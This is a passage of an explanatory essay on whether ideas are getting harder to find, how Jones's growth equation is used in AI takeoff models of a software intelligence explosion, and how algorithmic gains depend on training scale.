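Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of 35% a year continued for nearly half a century, but they found that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For crops, they compared yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on research to improve them. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, yields grew by a steady rate of about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold,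 depending on the crop. In medicine, they measured output by the decline in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also examined companies in Compustat, a database of firms' financial accounts. They considered these data lower in quality. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled.

| Where | What stands for A | Average change in research productivity per year |
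|---|---|---|
| US economy | TFP | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | transistors per chip | −6.8% |
| Four crops | yield | about −5% |
| Cancer and heart disease | reduction in mortality | about −5% |
| Firms | growth of the firm | about −10% |

These results are hard to reconcile with a β of zero within each product, which the models of Young, Peretto and others require. In most of the cases, A kept growing at a fairly stable rate because research effort rose fast enough to offset falling research productivity, so the results do not show that growth has stopped or must stop.

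### What counts as one idea

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues admit that they have no count of ideas, and they call even the question "What are the units of ideas?" troublesome. They instead define one idea as whatever raises the technology level, A, by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They describe this definition as convenient and common in the literature, and concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

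Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the working paper, questioned the convenient choice to measure progress by percentage growth. It accepted that progress was getting harder by that measure, then asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?"

Whether research productivity in chips has risen or fallen depends on whether progress is measured in transistors added or in percentage growth. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, and the number that engineers add each year grows by the same factor. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over that period, so research productivity fell 18-fold in percentage terms, but each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as one did in 1971.

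The benchmark can even decide whether β is zero. Let Romer's equation hold exactly, so that a fixed team raises A by 2% every year and β is zero. Now count ideas as Bloom and colleagues do, with each idea worth, say, 1%. The team has two ideas a year, every year, however many it has had already. In Jones's equation a stock that grows by the same amount each year has a β of one. The same research therefore has a β of zero when A is productivity and a β of one when A is the number of ideas. (In symbols, the number of ideas is proportional to ln A, and ln A rises in a straight line when A rises exponentially.)

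The percentage benchmark is still reasonable, because economists want to explain why incomes have grown by about 2% a year, and percentages are the natural unit for that. But the finding concerns how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth, and it is not evidence that people have become less inventive.

### How β changes with the yardstick

Economists can change units in a less drastic way and keep Jones's equation intact. Start from

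(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

and let a second economist measure technology as B = A^k, where k is any positive number. If k is 2, a doubling of A is a quadrupling of B. A small percentage change in A changes B by k times that percentage, so

(dB/dt) / B = k · δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The right side still contains A. Since A = B^(1/k), the factor A^(−β) equals B^(−β/k), which gives

(dB/dt) / B = (k · δ) · L^λ · B^(−β/k)

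This is Jones's equation with the same λ, but the constant δ is replaced by kδ and the difficulty parameter β by β/k. Returns to research, r, are therefore kλ/β instead of λ/β, even though both economists are describing the same researchers, discoveries and output.

For example, in one version of Solow's production function A multiplies all of output, and in the other it multiplies only labour, which has an exponent of two-thirds. To have the same effect on output, the multiplier on labour must equal the multiplier on output raised to the power k = 3/2.

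| | A multiplies output | A multiplies labour |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty parameter, β (with λ = 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Growth of A if research labour grows by 4% a year | 1.3% | 2% |
| Resulting growth of output, with capital and labour fixed | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two economists who used different columns would report different returns to research, but they would agree about everything that anyone could observe.

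The same arithmetic helps explain a puzzle in the results for chips and crops. For A to grow at a constant rate, research effort raised to the power λ must rise in proportion to A^β. If λ is 1, β is the logarithm of the rise in effort divided by the logarithm of the rise in A. For chips, effort rose 18-fold and A rose 3-million-fold, so β is about 0.19 and r is about 5. Crop yields rose only 1.8-fold in forty years while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, so β is between 3 and 5.3 and r is between 0.19 and 0.33. To keep up the same percentage growth after A has doubled, chip firms need 14% more researchers, while plant breeders need eight to forty times as many.

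Yet research productivity fell faster in chips, because it falls at β times the growth rate of A, and transistor counts double every two years. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that the steep decline in semiconductors may result from the massive expansion of research there.

Part of the reason plant breeding looks so much harder than chip design, possibly most of it, may be how progress is measured. Doubling a crop's yield doubles the food produced, but doubling a chip's transistor count need not double its usefulness. Suppose usefulness doubles only when the transistor count rises a thousandfold, which gives a k of about 0.1. Measured by usefulness, chips then have a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5, much closer to the values for crops.

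For AI software, too, an estimate of r is meaningful only if one knows what A measures, and r for algorithmic efficiency cannot replace r for TFP or for a test score without conversion. The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration stays the same under such a change of units, provided that the forecaster also converts the contribution of better software to research. But Steedman's objection still applies where a scale is only ordinal. Any formula that preserves the ranking is then equally valid, including formulas very different from A^k, and most of them would replace a constant β with one that drifts.

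### TFP, depreciation and patents

Alexey Guzey and co-authors challenged the aggregate result of Bloom and colleagues, arguing that TFP does not measure innovation. Solow had said, as Kurz quotes him, that he used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function, including slowdowns, better education and "all sorts of things". TFP also rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, even if nobody has invented anything. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that some TFP growth may come from such reallocation, but deny that a reasonable correction would change the basic result.

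Even if innovation had continued at its 1930s pace and the whole slowdown in TFP growth were a measurement error, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. For research productivity to have stayed constant, innovation would have to be running at 23 times its 1930s pace without showing up in TFP. Errors in TFP also don't affect the evidence from chips, because engineers can count transistors directly. Such errors are a bigger problem for precise estimates of β for the whole economy, such as Jones's value of 3, because any error in TFP growth directly affects those estimates.

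Julian Alston and Philip Pardey, who study agricultural research, object that knowledge depreciates. Designs in Romer's model last forever, but a wheat variety bred to resist a fungus loses its value when the fungus adapts, and breeders must replace it just to maintain yields. Yield growth doesn't count this maintenance work. If yields rise by 1.5% a year and would have fallen by 2% without research, breeders have added 3.5 percentage points to annual growth.

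This correction raises research productivity in every year, but it removes the decline only if the losses have accelerated. If research effort on a crop rose sixfold, breeders would be as productive as at the start only if their gross gains rose from 3.5% to 21% a year and the losses from 2% to 19.5%. Faster depreciation could well explain part of the decline, but hardly all of it in a case like this. In software, engineers may similarly tune a training method to one generation of chips and lose some of the gain when the company replaces them.

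A third group of critics doubts that slower growth comes from a decline in research productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first circulated in 2025, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They studied two steps between research and growth: how many patents firms obtain for their research, and how much firms grow as their patents increase. They found no general decline at the first step. Patents per unit of research input have increased, and the elasticity of patents to research input is flat or rising. At the second step, the relationship between growth in patents and growth in labour productivity has stayed positive and fairly steady. But the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

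According to figures reported in Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. To check whether newer patents are more trivial, Fort and colleagues also looked at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. By this measure, the telephone and the typewriter were breakthroughs. Firms now obtain three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Meanwhile, the stock market value of an average patent has fallen.

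The essay argues that improvements inside firms now add less to average productivity because the better firms no longer gain market share as they used to. The average depends on each firm's share of the market as well as on its methods. For example, if one firm has a productivity of 100 and 60% of the market, and another has a productivity of 50 and the remaining 40%, the average is 80. If both firms improve by 10% but the better one's share falls to 50%, the average rises to 82.5, a gain of about 3%. Ryan Decker and colleagues found this pattern in American data. The essay mentions market power, regulation and finance as possible causes, without claiming to know the actual cause.

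Neither side has refuted the other, partly because they count different things. Patents, like the designs in Romer's model, are counted one per invention, whatever their effect. If each patent adds a fixed amount to A, a team can produce patents at a constant rate for decades while the percentage growth of A falls, as Bloom and colleagues found. Text comparisons make it less likely that patents have become trivial, but they cannot measure the percentage by which a patent raises productivity. Markets explain some cases better than others. Crop yields might stagnate because farmers do not buy the best new seeds, as the essay suggests, but slow adoption cannot easily explain why each doubling of transistor density takes 18 times as many researchers.

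The disagreement affects what automated research could achieve. EIG, an American economic policy group, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, and AI could supply them in great numbers. If markets are the obstacle, many of the additional ideas would go unused. That would limit AI's effect on the wider economy more than its effect on AI software, because a laboratory that discovers a cheaper way to train a model can use it in its next training run without persuading anyone else to adopt it.

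## Takeoff models adopt Jones's equation, 2023–2026

Forecasters of AI takeoff kept Jones's equation but replaced its human researchers with AI systems. In Jones's model, researchers come from a population whose growth rate doesn't depend on what they discover. If AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Forecasters want to know whether this loop could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software, with hardware and human labour fixed. In Jones's equation, the answer depends on the two exponents, λ and β.

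### From human researchers to AI labour

| Jones's growth theory | Takeoff models |
|---|---|
| A: productivity of an economy | A: algorithmic efficiency |
| L: human researchers | L: AI labour, which is the compute that runs AI researchers multiplied by A |
| n: population growth | growth of effective compute, from more chips and from a higher A |
| λ: researchers duplicate each other's work | λ: AI researchers do too |
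| β: proportional gains in productivity get harder to find | β: proportional gains in efficiency get harder to find |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. If better software halved the compute needed for each token, the same chips would run twice as many researchers.

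The models differ in what they count as A and in how much else they model. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covers software, hardware research and rising spending on compute, and it allows for a period in which AI does only part of the research. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho took A to be the quality of algorithms and asked whether returns to research on them were high enough for an explosion. *GATE* applies separate versions of Jones's equation to software efficiency and hardware efficiency, with money rather than people as the research input in both.

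Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that AI able to do all AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends their work. Its technology level, S, includes every source of AI progress except more compute: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Forethought contrasts this approach with the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which relies more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI.

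Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, before any of these models, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote differential equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law. Jones's equation added a standard way to include diminishing returns, with parameters λ and β that can be estimated from data.

### A technology level with a unit

A is easier to measure in takeoff models than in growth theory. Steedman's objection about units does not apply to it there, because algorithmic efficiency is a ratio of two amounts of compute that a laboratory can measure.

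A also determines the size of the research force more directly in takeoff models than in growth theory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write the number of AI researchers as A · K / c, where K is the compute available for running them and c is the compute each would need if A were 1. This follows by simple arithmetic as long as A measures how efficiently a given system runs. Economists have no such formula for the number of human researchers that a rise in productivity will produce.

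Published estimates of returns to research mostly use training efficiency instead. More efficient training gives a laboratory a more capable model for the same compute, rather than more copies of the old one, so a forecaster has to assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in the number of copies. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

### The closed loop

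Begin with Jones's equation, where L is research labour:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Once AI systems do all the research, labour is compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C · A

Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If A doubles while compute stays fixed, the research force doubles too. This multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up with each doubling. If they are equal, A grows exponentially, as in Romer's model with a fixed number of researchers. If λ is smaller, growth slows towards zero. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so growth accelerates when r exceeds one.

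A small change in r around the threshold has only a small effect on early growth. With λ at 1, each doubling of A takes 8% longer than the last when r is 0.9 and 6% less time when r is 1.1, so someone who saw only the first few doublings could easily mistake one case for the other.

Even below the threshold, the loop amplifies growth in compute. Jones's long-run growth rate was λn/β, and n is now the growth rate of C plus that of A. Solving for the growth of A gives

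growth of A = r / (1 − r) · growth of C

If r is 0.5, software improves as fast as compute expands; if r is 0.8, it improves four times as fast, and the multiple grows without limit as r approaches one. A laboratory that keeps buying chips could therefore see very rapid software progress without an explosion in the strict sense.

### Tenfold speed in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the closed loop to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of the central estimates for three fields of AI in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference, λ − β = 0.39, is the exponent of A in the growth rate. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

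Recent estimates suggest that software alone doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, and Chan and colleagues use this as the length of the first doubling. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. To simplify the sum they count nine:

4.5 · (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that speed, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data and assumes full automation of AI research, which no company has achieved.

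A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.6, as if colleagues never duplicated each other's work and even made one another more productive. Jones introduced the parameter to represent duplication, and Ord restricts it to at most one, as do Whitfill and Wu. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 reduces r from 1.39 to 0.99, which is enough to eliminate the explosion.

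There is a case for lowering λ and β together. When research effort and A both grow steadily, λn equals βg, where g is the growth rate of A. Data from such a period determine the ratio r = λ/β but not λ and β separately, so r may be about right even if λ is too high. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, β would be 0.72, and growth would be ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. But λ may also be too high because the data understate the growth of research effort. If the actual percentage growth rate of effort were 1.4 times the measured rate, λ would be 1 and r would be 0.99.

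### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in two ways. They first counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding success) and language modelling, and compared the counts with estimates of how fast algorithms in each field had improved. Paper counts miss ideas that cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network, a technique that owes much to vision research.

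Their second measure was the staff and compute of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If progress has been steady, then

r = growth of A / (0.67 · growth of compute + 0.33 · growth of staff)

The weights are rough shares of research spending, assuming competitive markets. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3) and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (a factor of 3). This gives an r of about 0.96.

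That figure applies to a laboratory whose compute and labour both grow. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, so if labour has a weight of one third, r is a third as large. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction puts all their estimates below one.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range | r if only labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | published papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 0.6 |
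| Computer vision and reinforcement learning | published papers | above 1 in both, the lower being 1.2 | 0.7–2.1 in one, 0.4–2.7 in the other | 0.4 for the lower |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – | 0.3 |
| AI software as a whole (Forethought) | earlier estimates, adjusted by judgement | – | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |

The ranges for papers are 90% credible intervals, and Forethought's is the range it used as an input to its simulations. Forethought's figure already accounts for compute being fixed, but it also includes an upward adjustment because AI researchers would become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Forethought therefore estimates a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

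The estimate from OpenAI's records depends heavily on the assumed growth rate of A. Ho and Whitfill's figure of threefold growth per year means that A doubled about every seven and a half months. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the same formula would give an r of 1.6, or 0.5 with only labour growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low. Correcting them makes an explosion look more likely, although some of the measured progress may have depended on growing compute.

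Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute also leaves out academic research, from which the company benefits. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistics of this kind would settle the matter and propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each can discover.

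### Can labour replace research compute?

Dividing r by three assumes a particular relationship between labour and compute. Researchers need compute for experiments, and more careful thought can replace some experiments but perhaps not others. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and the scarce input limits production.

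Whitfill and Wu derived the condition for explosive growth in each case, with research compute fixed. In the notation used here, with γ as the weight on compute, it is

| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| In between (σ = 1) | (1 − γ) · λ > β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

The middle condition, with a γ of two-thirds, gives Ho and Whitfill's division by three. The last condition is very demanding because it requires a negative β. Proportional improvements would then get easier as A rises, so a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

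Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If labour and compute were complements, the laboratories should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Instead the share grew, and Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which allows for an intelligence explosion.

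Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As those runs grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but laboratories spent more on experiments relative to staff. Firms spend this way when inputs are complements, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

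The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, which could seriously distort the second estimate. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the possibility that larger models require larger experiments.

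Software progress could accelerate greatly even if labour and compute are complements. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson finds that, at a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula gives a maximum of 2^5, or 32. At a σ of 0.5, the maximum would be only twofold. Small differences in σ below one therefore change the maximum greatly, and nobody has estimated σ closely enough to choose between these values.

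Better software might also relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If experiments can stay the same effective size while A rises, the same chips can run more of them, so labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A. The condition is then λ > β again, for any σ. But if experiments have to match the largest training runs, the gain cancels out, because better software increases the effective size of those runs and the experiments must grow with them. Which case applies depends largely on whether researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large ones.

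### Why the equation reaches infinity

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The doubling times, 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 and so on, form a geometric series that sums to about 19 months. The equation therefore reaches a finite-time singularity, where A becomes infinite, less than two months after growth has become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues do not expect a singularity, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that Jones's equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes.

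Ord traces the singularity to the equation's form. In Jones's equation the growth of A depends on a power of A, and with a power law any lasting acceleration, however slight, leads to infinity at a finite date. He compares it with

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. After n doublings, when n is large, the next ones take times roughly proportional to 1/n, 1/(n+1), 1/(n+2) and so on. These times shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so A stays finite at every time even though it eventually outgrows any exponential.

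The power law and an equation of Ord's kind would be hard to distinguish using early data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second 3.4, as in the example, the power law predicts 2.6 months for the third. An equation of Ord's kind, with its constants chosen to match the first two doublings, predicts 2.8. But growth reaches ten times its initial rate after 17 months under the power law and after about 34 under the alternative. Economists chose the power law for convenience when studying growth of a few percent a year, where the choice made little difference.

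Ord also stresses the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next, which would have to shrink towards zero for a singularity to occur. Large training runs can now last three months or more. That is already longer than the third doubling in the example, and the ninth doubling would have to take about 16 days. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways round this, including repeatedly improving an already trained model, but they consider it unclear how much these could help.

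Forethought deals with the singularity by lowering r as software approaches a ceiling. Each doubling reduces r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought guesses that the ceiling lies 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first AI able to automate all AI research. If the ceiling is ten powers of ten away, or about 33 doublings, and r starts at 1.2, r falls below one after five or six doublings. Progress then slows, even though A could still rise more than a hundred-million-fold. If r starts at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, progress accelerates for 24 doublings.

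These simulations also include an immediate speedup when automation arrives, with a median of eightfold. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Much of this speed comes from the initial speedup and would not require r to exceed one.

### The pace of progress in 2026

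In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

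Earlier that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had reported on a second company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

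Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Other observers explain the same data without appealing to research done by AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same change in training methods, made a year later. To explain OpenAI's loss, *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the company had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years and then applied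 two years of human research and its accumulated compute all at once.

Even if AI assistance caused all of the acceleration, the data would not show whether r exceeds one. A one-time increase in research labour raises the growth rate even when r is below one, though only temporarily if compute is fixed. Evidence that r exceeds one would require progress to keep accelerating without more compute, but the leading laboratories keep adding it.

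The loss figures are also an imperfect measure of A, because loss can fall seven times as fast without algorithmic efficiency growing seven times as fast. To convert one rate into the other, a forecaster needs the curve that relates loss to compute, and must then separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

Testing whether a single number can describe AI software requires at least two measures of the same systems, to see whether they move together. The pace of one measure is not enough, because it can speed up or slow down whether a growth model has one technology level or several. Pretraining loss and capability have already diverged. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's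 GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A forecaster who used loss to measure A would have recorded almost no progress between the two models.

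## Algorithmic gains that depend on the scale of training, 2025–2026

Effective compute, A · C, describes AI progress correctly only if better methods are neutral, meaning that they save the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Economists can rarely test for neutrality because they can't rerun a national economy with less capital, but AI researchers can train models with old and new methods at several scales and compare the results.

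### When a gain is a single number

Let G(C) be the compute-equivalent gain of a new method: the factor by which the old method's compute must rise to match the new method trained with compute C. With P for performance,

P_old(G · C) = P_new(C)

On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, tripling the compute moves a point the same distance to the right wherever it starts. The gain G is therefore the same at every scale only if the new method's curve is the old curve shifted sideways. If the curves have different slopes, the gain depends on the amount of compute C, and there is no single technology level A by which to multiply C to get effective compute.

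A slight difference in slope is enough. Suppose that error falls as (C/C0)^(−0.05) with the old method and as (C/C0)^(−0.055) with the new one, where C0 is the compute at which they perform equally well. Then

(G · C/C0)^(−0.05) = (C/C0)^(−0.055), which gives G = (C/C0)^0.1

The gain is about 2 when C is a thousand times C0, and about 4 when C is a million times C0. At a thousandth of C0 it is 0.5, so a researcher who tried the new method on a very small model would conclude that it was half as efficient as the old one. The gain also depends on which method's compute is fixed. The old method needs 4 times as much compute to match the new one trained with a million times C0, but if the old method is trained with that amount, the new one matches it with only 3.5 times less. A neutral improvement would give the same factor in both comparisons.

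The gain can also depend on the test. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that builds coding models, compares its training recipe with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. Magic calculates that it needs 48 times less compute to match DeepSeek's model on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning.

### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

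*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of neutrality. It examines which innovations made up the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers began with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a model for an alternative and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. No swap increased the compute needed by a factor of two or more.

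| Component | Newer version compared with older | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (how a unit responds to its input) | SwiGLU, GeLU | 1.17 |
| Encoding of word order | rotary, sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Normalization (rescaling of signals) | before each layer, after it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer (how training adjusts the weights) | AdamW, SGD | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | several common ones | under 1.05 |

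The gains were also smaller in combination. The separate gains, including the one from adopting the Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare the ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates each one's contribution. A forecaster therefore cannot calculate A by multiplying published gains.

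Gundlach and colleagues then compared two whole designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Text is never fully predictable, so they subtracted the loss that no model could avoid. The remaining loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for Transformers. By the same algebra as in the example, the Transformer's gain grows as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9-fold at about 10^15 operations and 29-fold at roughly 3 × 10^16.

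Most of the smaller components hardly affected the slope. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them to their 2017 versions, the Transformer's exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. They treat these components as neutral, although that difference would nearly double the gain over a millionfold increase in compute.

They identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Under the rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, a laboratory with ten times the compute makes its model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much data. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, it multiplies both by about 3.2. The two rules give similar results for training runs of around 10^20 operations, but Chinchilla's advantage grows in larger runs. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small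 size of the models used to derive it.

### Progress in small and large training runs

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla's rule and 2.6-fold to everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%.

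Less than 88% of the gain required larger runs, because Transformers were already several times as efficient as LSTMs in small runs. At 10^16 operations, the same innovations together yield about a 20-fold gain, or 4.3 doublings. The other 7.4 doublings, about 63% of the total, appear only with more compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using an earlier version of the results.

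| Period | Compute per training run | Total gain | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 | grows with the historical trend | 3,360 | 11 months |
| 2012–2023 | stays at 10^16 operations | about 20 | 31 months |
| 2017–2025 | grows with the historical trend | 21,400 | 7 months |
| 2017–2025 | stays at 10^18 operations | 155 | 13 months |

Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so even the doubling times at fixed compute make progress look steadier than it was.

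Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought points out that if most gains appear only in larger runs, the cap alone would remain effective for longer.

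The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight graphics processors over three days, and they extrapolate from about 10^17 operations to more than 10^22. If the difference between the two exponents varied by up to 25% either way, with the measured result at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The published total has already fallen by half from the 6,930 given in the conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The share from scale-dependent innovations has changed less, from 91% at 2025 compute levels in *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, to 88% at 2023 compute levels in the latest version.

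Some errors probably exaggerate the scale dependence and others understate it. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, one estimating it at 7-fold for 10^22 operations and the other at 20-fold for 10^20.

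### Software progress as a residual

Suppose a company adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer that is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every scale, and trains the same design with more compute every year. The company's efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, even without any new discoveries.

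In Jones's equation A rises only through research, so growth of this kind does not belong in it. If an analyst keeps comparing new models with one old method, the measured growth of A has two parts:

measured growth of A = growth at fixed compute + ε · growth of C

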